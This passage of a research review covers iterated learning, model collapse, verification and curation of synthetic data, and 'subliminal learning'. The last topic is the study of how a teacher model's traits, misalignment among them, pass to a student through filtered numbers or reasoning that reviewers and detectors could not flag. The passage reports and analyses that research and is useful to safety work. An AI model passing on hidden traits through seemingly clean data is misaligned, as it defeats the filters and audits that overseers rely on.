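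### Drift towards what learners already expect

Information passed along a chain of learners can also change in a predictable direction. Psychologists have studied this in people since at least 1932, when Frederic Bartlett used chains of people to expose their hidden biases. The process is now called iterated learning. Each person learns from the previous person's output and produces examples for the next.

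*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out what such a chain converges to. A Bayesian learner has a prior, the probability $P(h)$ it gives to each hypothesis $h$ before seeing data. After seeing data $d$, it updates to a posterior, $P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)P(h)$. For a language model, the prior stands for whatever its architecture and earlier training make easy to learn. The paper assumes that all the learners share one prior and that each draws its hypothesis at random from its posterior.

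Suppose that a teacher's hypothesis were already a random draw from the prior. Its data would then occur with the overall probabilities $P(d)$ that the prior implies. The chance that the student ends up with hypothesis $h'$ is

$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = P(h')$$

So the student's hypothesis is also a draw from the prior, and a chain that reaches the prior stays there. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the chain approaches the prior from any starting point. The first teacher's influence fades because its data entered the chain only once, while the prior acts at every step.

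A small example shows the speed. Let $r$ be the rate at which a model recommends the cautious option, and give every student a Beta(7, 3) prior. This is equivalent to having already seen seven cautious answers and three bold ones, so the student expects a rate of 0.7. It then sees ten of its teacher's answers. If $k$ of them are cautious, the mean of its posterior is $(7+k)/20$, and since $k$ averages $10r$,

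$$E[r_{n+1}] = \frac{7+10\,r_n}{20} = 0.35 + 0.5\,r_n$$

If a chain starts at 0.2, its expected value moves to 0.45, then 0.575, then about 0.64, halving its distance from 0.7 each time. A single chain keeps fluctuating indefinitely and spends about two-thirds of its time between 0.56 and 0.84.

More data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. With 1,000 answers per generation, the gap would close by about 1% each time and take about 70 generations to halve. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that when learners choose among a discrete set of languages, the chain can preserve what it teaches if each generation trains slightly longer than the one before.

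The result changes if learners pick the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. Griffiths and Kalish analyse two languages that use the same names for half of all objects. A learner hears a speaker name one object. In the version I use here as an illustration, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time.

When the prior gives one language a probability of 60%, learners who choose at random, in proportion to each language's probability, end up speaking it 60% of the time. Learners who always pick the more probable language end up speaking it about 95% of the time, because they choose the language the prior favours whenever an example is uninformative. A prior of 90% leads to the same 95%. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis. If that accurately describes language models, their chains may exaggerate small biases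 that learners who choose at random would only reproduce.

### Telling the two kinds of drift apart

Random loss and drift to a prior can both reduce the variety in a chain. Running several chains from different starting points distinguishes the two, because drift to a shared prior leads every chain to the same distribution, while the outcome of random loss depends on the starting point and varies from chain to chain.

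In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. They used the answer to simulate ten new flips, and repeated this for 12 steps in each of 100 chains. The model's weights never changed. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails, as chains of people do. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as GPT-4's prior, but that interpretation is disputed.

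Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, asked why a model would have a prior that coins are totally biased. A model with no prior, which just repeats the proportion it has seen, would give the same result. The proportion in its chain would vary randomly until all ten flips came up the same, and then stay fixed. A chain that began with three heads in ten would end at all heads 30% of the time, for the same reason as in the resampling chain.

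They varied the starting value to find out. GPT-4o mini behaved like this wandering chain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every starting value, and for the two Claude models it was around one half. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, so reaching the same end point from every start doesn't necessarily reflect a belief about coins. When asked how long a man of a given age would live, all the models converged regardless of the starting age. Cui and Yu didn't test the GPT-4 version that Zhu and Griffiths used, but their explanation is at least as good as the explanation that the model believes coins have two heads.

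Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran similar tests on whole texts. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models and instructions to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text. To measure the pull towards a common end point, they checked how well a text's initial properties predicted its final ones. Toxic language fell quickly to almost nothing. Open-ended instructions produced a stronger pull than rephrasing, probably because they leave more room for the model's own tendencies. The end points also differed between models, as GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts while GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

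### Tests of the theory on language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed the theory for models that pick the most probable hypothesis. It predicts that a chain will settle on a hypothesis the prior favours, unless something filters the output. In their main test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral worked out which of five objects switched on a light, then wrote examples for the next model to read in its prompt. Uncertainty among the 243 possible rules fell almost to zero, as predicted.

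To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and hinted in the prompt that it should be off. When the examples gave little evidence against the hint, the bias came to dominate at five of the six strengths they tried, but it spread less easily when the evidence was stronger. In a related test without filtering, 70% to 90% of chains ended with the screen off in two versions of GPT-3.5 and in Claude 3 Haiku, compared with only 20% in Mixtral. The results gave more support to the prediction that chains settle than to the prediction that the prior determines where they settle.

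Ren and colleagues also retrained a model's weights. In repeated rounds, Llama-2-7B wrote answers, another model judged them, and the researchers used preference optimisation to train Llama on the results. Its answers grew steadily longer. That fits the theory, but the bias may have come from the judge preferring long answers rather than from Llama's own prior.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) came closer to the conditions of the theorem. The researchers built restarted chains of ten generations from LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, so every learner in a chain began with the same prior. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers made five predictions and report that all five held, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

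Rare grammatical constructions disappeared first. In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for purely syntactic patterns. Sampling loss could explain much of both findings, since frequency predicted well how long a construction survived.

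The verbs are better evidence for a prior. The share of regular forms in English rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and German and Turkish also became more regular. By the third generation the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung", while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Resampling alone could hardly have produced "wringed", though it could have eliminated "wrung".

The prediction that word use would narrow has weaker support. Guo and colleagues cite a fall in the Zipf exponent, which measures how steeply word frequency drops from the most common words to rarer ones. A lower exponent means relatively more use of rarer words, unless the vocabulary also shrank.

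Their most distinctive prediction concerned compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The steady growth of bias in Ren's theory doesn't predict this reversal. Guo and colleagues explain it with later work on human language, in which pressure to be learnable first creates structure and then, when there is no need to communicate, destroys it. Chains that began with artificially regular text started higher, at 0.52, and ended at 0.33. A shared prior would produce similar final scores, but scores in the original chains were still falling at the end, so the two sets may not have converged.

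### What the drifts do to evidence of descent

Two chains from the same teacher will lose different things at random, so if two models lack the same rare fact, they may descend from a model that had already lost it. But this is weak evidence of descent. A fact with a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation gives a likelihood ratio of only $1/0.37$, or about 2.7, in favour of a shared source, compared with 100 for an error with a 1% chance of appearing. After ten separate generations, the chance of loss is 84% and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

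Drift to a prior is more misleading, because it makes unrelated chains agree. In the Beta example, chains that start at 0.2 and 0.95 both end up around 0.7. An investigator who saw only the finished models could easily mistake their shared caution for inheritance. This is the model equivalent of polygenesis, and the problem gets worse with every generation. Sampling settings can have the same effect. Guo and colleagues had their models draw each token only from the most probable candidates that together made up 95% of the probability, so every chain lost its least probable tokens in the same way.

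The remedy is a control chain that starts from the same base model but with a different teacher. If it ends up with the same trait, the trait is weak evidence of which model taught which. The control would still be needed if collapse were prevented, because *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that political bias in GPT-2 kept growing even when collapse was under control.

The theorem also assumes that every learner has the same prior, which is roughly true of a restarted chain but not of a lineage that passes from one company's base model to another's. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* lists the case of learners with different biases as an open question. The telephone games suggest that each model would move the text towards its own end point, so the last few models in a mixed chain could matter more than the first.

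## The view that real data and selection keep a chain stable

In the experiments where models degraded most, each generation trained only on its predecessor's text, and the researchers discarded everything older. Developers of large models instead train on old and new text together, because old web pages stay online and the next crawl collects them along with the new ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) call the first arrangement replacing data and the second accumulating it. They found that error keeps growing under replacement and usually levels off under accumulation.

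### Why accumulation limits the error

Their proof uses linear regression. Take $T$ examples with $d$ features each, and put the features in a matrix $X$. The labels follow a true rule $w^*$ plus random noise $E_1$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares recovers the rule with some error:

$$\hat w_1 = w^* + A E_1, \qquad A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

The fitted model then labels the same examples, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. Under replacement, each fitted rule is the previous model's rule plus a new error, so $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + A E_n$.

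Under accumulation, the $n$th model trains on $n$ batches of equal size, and its fit is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The older batches together give $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the newest gives $\hat w_{n-1} + A E_n$. Therefore

$$\hat w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\hat w_{n-1} + A E_n\right) = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{A E_n}{n}$$

The noise in each generation is independent, so the expected squared errors add up. If the features are independent and have unit variance, the first model's error is $e_1 = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$, and

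$$\text{replace: } n\,e_1 \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } e_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e_1 \approx 1.64\,e_1$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. The larger training set explains only part of this difference. If the $n$th model trains on $n$ batches that all come from the model just before it, the error is $\sum 1/i$ times the first model's, which is about 5.2 times after 100 generations and grows without limit.

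By then only 1% of the accumulated data is real, so the bound doesn't depend on real data keeping a fixed share. *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes* (November 2026), cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, makes a similar case for repeatedly fitting bell curves.

By this formula, accumulation keeps the second generation's error in every later model at half strength, and the tenth generation's at a tenth. Suppose two chains split after the third generation. They share the noise in the original data, but so would any two models trained on that data. They also share $1/4 + 1/9$ of $e_1$, which is more than half of all the error that generated data will ever add. If language models behave similarly, accumulation should leave good evidence of early common ancestry and very little evidence of later steps.

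### Tests on language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. Each generation started from new random weights. The researchers measured loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories.

For a 9-million-parameter model, the loss began at 1.82. When each generation's data replaced the earlier data, the loss rose to 2.39 in the fourth generation and 2.91 in the tenth, raising perplexity from about 6 at the start to 18. When the data accumulated instead, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth generation, slightly better than at the start. Enlarging the training set while still replacing the data gave a loss of 2.18, so more data alone didn't prevent the damage. Three larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, showed the same pattern.

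Sampling temperature had a large effect. At a temperature of 0.3, which concentrates the output on the most probable tokens, ten generations of replacement raised the loss to 9.85. Accumulation at the same temperature still gave a loss of 1.75 in the fourth generation.

This is good evidence that replacement caused much of the damage in earlier experiments. It is weaker evidence that accumulation is safe over a long chain, because losses for accumulation are reported only up to the fourth generation, and the accumulation models also trained for more steps.

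### Keeping a fixed share of real data

A developer can instead include the original data in every generation's training set. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) analyses a continued chain in which each model trains on $n$ real examples and $\lambda n$ generated ones. The paper proves that the chain stays near the best model available if the first model is already close to the real data and the share of real data is high enough.

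The mean of a bell curve shows why real data has this effect. If $\delta_t$ is the distance between the model's mean and the mean of the real sample, then averaging the real and generated examples gives, apart from sampling noise,

$$\delta_{t+1} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\delta_t$$

With equal amounts of real and generated data, the distance halves every generation. Bertrand and colleagues found that an image generator trained on this mixture kept producing faces about as good as those from a generator retrained only on real photographs, while training only on its own pictures made its faces worse. Similarly, Shumailov and colleagues found only a small loss in a chain with 10% original data.

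The same pull would erase evidence of descent. An error that one generation introduced would shrink to about a thousandth of its size after ten more, whereas accumulation would preserve it. So two chains can both have stable quality but differ greatly in how much of their ancestry can be recovered.

This proof assumes that each model is trained starting from its predecessor's weights. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that they know of no leading model made this way. They also stress that the proof's conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. The proof suits families of open models better, since people often fine-tune a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

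### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Three define it as a rise in average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four define it by changes in the output, which may lose variety, merge or drop whole clusters of the data, lose rare content, or include things the real data never contained. The last defines it as a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

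The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not another. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies a stricter test by comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of real data. Accumulation fails this test even in the regression where its error is bounded. Ten batches of real data would reduce the error to about a tenth of $e_1$, while one real batch and nine generated ones leave it at $1.55\,e_1$.

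This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They study a regression in which a share $p$ of the $N$ examples follows a slightly wrong rule. The fit ends up between the two rules, a fraction $p$ of the way towards the wrong one, so for large $N$

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p^2c^2$$

where $c^2$ is the mean squared gap between the rules. The first term shrinks as data are added, but the second doesn't unless $p$ goes to zero or the generated data improve. The authors warn that as little as 1% generated data can be enough for this. That is true in the limit, but if $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, a 1% share adds only 0.0001, which matters once there are around 10,000 examples per feature. A 10% share matters at around 100. In their own test with GPT-2, a moderate share of generated stories slowed improvement, and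 the authors expected a plateau with more data.

So the error can stay bounded even if generated data brings almost no benefit or the model loses rare content. If a subject accounts for one token in 10,000 and the model's loss on those tokens doubles from 3 to 6, the average loss rises by only 0.0003. The improvement in the accumulating TinyStories chain was more than 200 times as large.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something like this in their image models. When face data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The model could still reproduce glasses when the researchers gave it a photograph of someone wearing them. For tracing ancestry, this means that a direct probe may recover knowledge that a sample of the model's ordinary output doesn't contain. (Average error also rose slowly in this experiment despite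 accumulation, an exception the authors leave unexplained.)

Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect rare content to disappear, though they don't know how much or how fast. They reject the prediction that future models will become useless. They calculate that, at the scale of the public web, a chain that only resampled its data could run through trillions of models before anyone noticed the onset of total collapse. Rare facts can disappear much sooner. In the earlier example with 1,000 passages per generation, a fact found in one passage in 1,000 would probably disappear within ten generations, while the collapse of everything to a single passage could take about 2,000.

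An average over many chains can also mislead, because a developer trains one large model and can't average the results of many attempts. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by the probability that a single chain ends far from the truth.

### Checking generated data

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They select examples by running the code, checking the answers or asking another model to pick the best. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of selection on a task with exact answers, computing the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. A generator trained on 200,000 correct examples got 20.2% of new matrices right to within 1%. At least one of its 50 leading candidate answers was right 60.4% of the time. The one it rated most probable of these was right only 19.2% of the time, so the model often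 produced the right answer without being able to pick it out.

They then trained new models from scratch on the generator's answers. Even 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier removed every answer that was off by more than 1%, accuracy nearly doubled.

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability $p$, and the verifier keeps a fraction $\phi$ of right answers and $\psi$ of wrong ones. In Feng and colleagues' theory, which assumes yes-or-no labels and unlimited data, the student learns the right rule if right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering:

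$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

A verifier that keeps every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones can compensate for a generator that is wrong almost 80% of the time. But a better model isn't always a better verifier. In one experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries to train a student model. Selection by the stronger Llama-3 helped about as little as random selection, while Llama-2's own selection produced a student better than the generator. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites recent work in which biased selection sped up collapse.

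In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. Its best score on FID, a measure of distance from real images, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without the verifier, quality degraded severely. The strongest verifier was trained on those 60,000 digits, so the improvement came less from the generator itself than from real data reaching it through the filter.

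They also prove, for linear regression, that such a chain ends up at the verifier's own estimate of the truth if each generation gets more data. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model improves at first and then stalls or gets worse. After enough rounds, the verifier's errors replace the first teacher's.

### Selection towards what a curator prefers

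A verifier can check answers to a maths problem, for example, but it has no right answer to check values against. When people or models choose the outputs they like best, their choices become the standard. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which each model trains on outputs a curator chose from the previous model. According to Yi and colleagues, the paper shows that the chain converges on the outputs with the highest reward and loses its diversity.

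The usual description of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a curator picks an output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ scores how much the curator likes it. If the curator chooses from large pools, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Suppose a curator picks a cautious answer over a bold one 52.5% of the time, a difference of 0.1 in $r$, and the first model gives both equally often. After ten rounds, 73% of answers are cautious, and after 50 rounds, 99% are. The preference is too slight to notice in any single choice, but every round applies it again, so the models' answers eventually become far more one-sided than the curator's own choices.

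*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adds a second curator. The model's owner filters its outputs before training, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. If the owner and the public have some favourite outputs in common, only those survive. If they have none in common, the public's preferences only decide which of the owner's favourites survive. The paper also proves that when the two disagree, no process of this kind can at once preserve what only one of them values, give both equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model.

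The owner's advantage depends partly on how the loop is set up, since the equation that updates the model applies only the owner's filter. If both filters acted on the same distribution in every round, the chain would approach whatever had the highest combined score, regardless of which filter came first. The paper's GPT-2 test supports the simplest case, in which both curators wanted four-word responses and the average length reached four words within ten rounds. The test with conflicting preferences is hard to interpret because the paper gives two different ranges for the lengths the owner wanted.

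Real data can also counter this pull. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image generator produced more and more aeroplanes because curation favoured them over the nine other kinds of picture. Mixing in real photographs brought the proportions back towards those of the original data, but a small amount of real data wasn't enough when someone chose the preferences to mislead the model.

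Curation makes it harder to identify a model's teachers, because two chains with unrelated teachers but the same curator will develop the same preferences. A control chain with a different teacher would reveal the curator's influence only if it also used that curator.

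## The view that traits pass through data that shows no sign of them

A verifier can remove wrong answers from generated data, but a student may learn things from its teacher that no verifier would detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported that a model trained only on lists of numbers came to prefer owls because the model that generated the numbers preferred them. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

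### The experiment and its controls

The teacher and the student begin as the same model. The researchers give the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation) about loving owls. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tune the original model on these replies, without the system prompt, and ask this student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

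Training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so a control student learns from numbers that the same model wrote without the owl prompt. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control.

Misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour that developers try to prevent, passed in the same way. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student of a misaligned teacher still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) later measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After the student trained on a malicious teacher's numbers, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned,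 compared with none of the original model's.

Traits also passed through computer code and through step-by-step reasoning about maths problems. In the reasoning experiment, which is the closest to real practice, Cloud's team kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment, much as a careful developer would. The misaligned teacher's student still became misaligned, while the students of aligned teachers did not.

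To check whether the filters had missed signs of the trait, the researchers read many examples themselves and asked language models to look for it. Neither method found it reliably. Better evidence came from changing the student model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a clue with a general meaning, the Qwen students should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and the researchers think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

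### Learning digits from noise

The same thing happens in a far simpler network, where the cause is easier to see. The network classifies handwritten digits, with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher trains on real digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student begins with the teacher's starting weights. It sees only images of random noise and the teacher's three extra outputs for those images, which it learns to match.

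Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times. The students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

A trait can pass through data that shows no sign of it because all of a network's outputs depend on the same inner layers. Suppose a network has one inner weight $w = 1$, a digit output equal to $2w$ and an extra output equal to $3w$. Training the teacher on digits raises its $w$ to 1.1, which also raises its extra output from 3 to 3.3. A student that starts at $w = 1$ and is trained only to produce 3.3 as its extra output must also raise $w$ to 1.1, so its digit output rises to 2.2, like the teacher's. A student from a different base might compute its digit output as $-2w$. The same training would then move that output from −2 to −2.2,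 away from the teacher's.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. In outline, let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$ the teacher's weights after a small change. Let $f_0(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the outputs for input $x$ before and after that change, and let the matrix $J(x)$ record how much each output responds to each weight at $\theta_0$. For a small change,

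$$f_T(x) - f_0(x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta_T$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. Averaged over the inputs, its weights change by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, E_x\!\left[J(x)^\top \big(f_T(x)-f_0(x)\big)\right] \approx \eta\, E_x\!\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two changes is therefore

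$$\Delta_T^\top \Delta_S \approx \eta\, E_x\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative for any inputs, so imitating the teacher on noise or lists of numbers can't move the student away from it. If the teacher changed by one gradient step that reduced some loss, such as its error in classifying digits, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged. A student that learns from sampled text instead of probabilities follows a similar gradient on average, with sampling noise added.

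If the student and teacher have different bases, $J^\top J$ becomes a product of the student's matrix and the teacher's, and the inner product can have either sign.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's behaviour will change, because the student's movement may be too small to affect it. The proof covers a single small step of plain gradient descent. Real training takes thousands of steps, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the step for each weight, which can change the sign of the inner product. The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. An owl teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt has the same weights as the student at the start of training, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

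Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many steps in the digit network. The imitation gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps. Its average cosine with the direction of better classification was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed the component in that direction at every step, the student imitated the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. A defence that only weakened the alignment early in training left accuracy at 49%.

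Liu and colleagues found a similar build-up in language models. They scored each number list by how much a trait prompt raised its probability. The score correlated only weakly with the effect of a single training step on that list (0.05 to 0.27). When they trained students for 200 steps on groups of lists with different scores, the correlation with the total movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

### What carries the trait

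An early explanation, from Zur and colleagues in 2025, is token entanglement. A model has many more tokens than internal dimensions to represent them, so making one token more likely can also make an unrelated one more likely. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher with a preference for owls will write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" will also become more likely to say "owl".

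*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this for a teacher with a favourite digit. The experimenters replaced the vector that a student uses to score that digit with others that overlapped to varying degrees with the vectors of neighbouring tokens. With no overlap, there was no sign of the preference, and the effect generally grew with the overlap. But *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between two tokens can mean four things: the tokens vary together in the output, their vectors point in similar directions, the animal can be read from the model's internal state, or this state controls the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

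Schrodi and colleagues showed that entanglement doesn't fully explain how the trait passes to students, because students still acquired it when the training data excluded entangled tokens. They attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training stopped the transfer.

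*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found support for both accounts. The trait, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions, passed to students in seven of eight models, though the shifts were at most about ten percentage points. In Qwen, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, and the remainder was within the noise. Yet token entanglement predicted which letters passed most strongly. The signal may enter training through the divergence tokens, while entanglement affects what the student learns from it.

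Neither account explains how training on scattered tokens produces a general fondness for owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its activations (its internal state as it processes text). They estimated the vector for loving cats by comparing the model's activations under a cat prompt and a neutral prompt.

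Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the effect on the student. Adding the vector to a teacher with no cat prompt produced numbers that passed on the trait. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. The vectors also predicted which of 16 animals students would learn to like. When an animal's vector had no effect on the original model's preferences, training on numbers didn't pass on a preference for that animal.

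This account also explains why the student needs the same base model as the teacher. A steering vector changes both what the teacher writes about and small habits peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the changes in subject matter but leaves the habits, and only a student with the same internal layout will learn the vector from them. The account also helps with the theorem's difficulty over prompts. Adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a constant term in the network, so a prompt that acts like a steering vector also acts like a change in weights. This account is the best of the three explanations, but it leaves up to half of the effect in students unexplained, and most of the evidence comes from teachers with system prompts.

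A result in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) fits with this. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which made the shared weights more idiosyncratic. Transfer rose by a factor of 1.9 in Google's open model Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama.

The student's trait may differ somewhat from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers that preferred particular colours, animals or cities, then measured every other preference in the same category. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of those a closely related answer did. An investigator who asks a suspected student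 only about emerald could therefore miss the inherited preference.

### Does it depend on low-rank training?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is a quirk of one training method, LoRA. They trained Qwen students on the outputs of a teacher that favored wolves, and varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which is its inner dimension. The original model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. The students mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning did not pass on a preference for any animal they tested. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three different models.

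Subliminal learning doesn't require low-rank training, so "artefact" is too strong a word. It also occurs in the digit network, which has no adapters and in which every weight is trained. Nief's team used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for all ranks, although low ranks need larger steps. Later experiments with Qwen tuned the learning rate for each rank, and the trait then passed at low ranks too. High ranks and full fine-tuning also passed on the trait, but they needed more data, up to a million number lists instead of 10,000.

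Nief and colleagues' other finding, which has held up better, is that the trait often appears only when the student is given the same system prompt as in training. Students trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves 98% of the time under that prompt and 1% under Qwen's default prompt. A test that used a different prompt from the one in training could therefore miss the trait.

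### Replications

Nobody can now repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments directly, because the fine-tuning service they relied on is no longer available. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on open models and confirmed the general finding in Qwen. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely to name those animals than control students were.

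Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, Qwen students named him in 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Traits also passed through chess moves, though more weakly than through numbers. The effect grew stronger when the teacher was restricted to one-digit numbers, even though this should have left less room for a hidden signal. The researchers have no firm explanation.

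The effect is also weak in Llama. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Liu and colleagues found an average owl preference of 18%, with huge variation between runs, and almost no preference for four other animals.

Liu's team also tested transfer between models. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number lists, and each student trained on the 10,000 that its own starting model scored as most favourable to the trait. Each cell shows the rate of owl preference, then the rate of misaligned answers.

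| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% / 45.2% | 1.0% / 0.4% | 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Llama | 1.0% / 0.4% | 6.8% / 0.8% | 1.5% / 0.4% |
| Gemma | 2.1% / 0.0% | 0.8% / 0.8% | 29.3% / 8.2% |

Choosing favourable number lists should have helped traits transfer between different models, yet no student whose base model differed from its teacher's did more than slightly prefer owls. The need for a shared base is therefore well established for number lists. The Llama and Ministral results show that a shared base often isn't enough for transfer.

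### Transfer between different models

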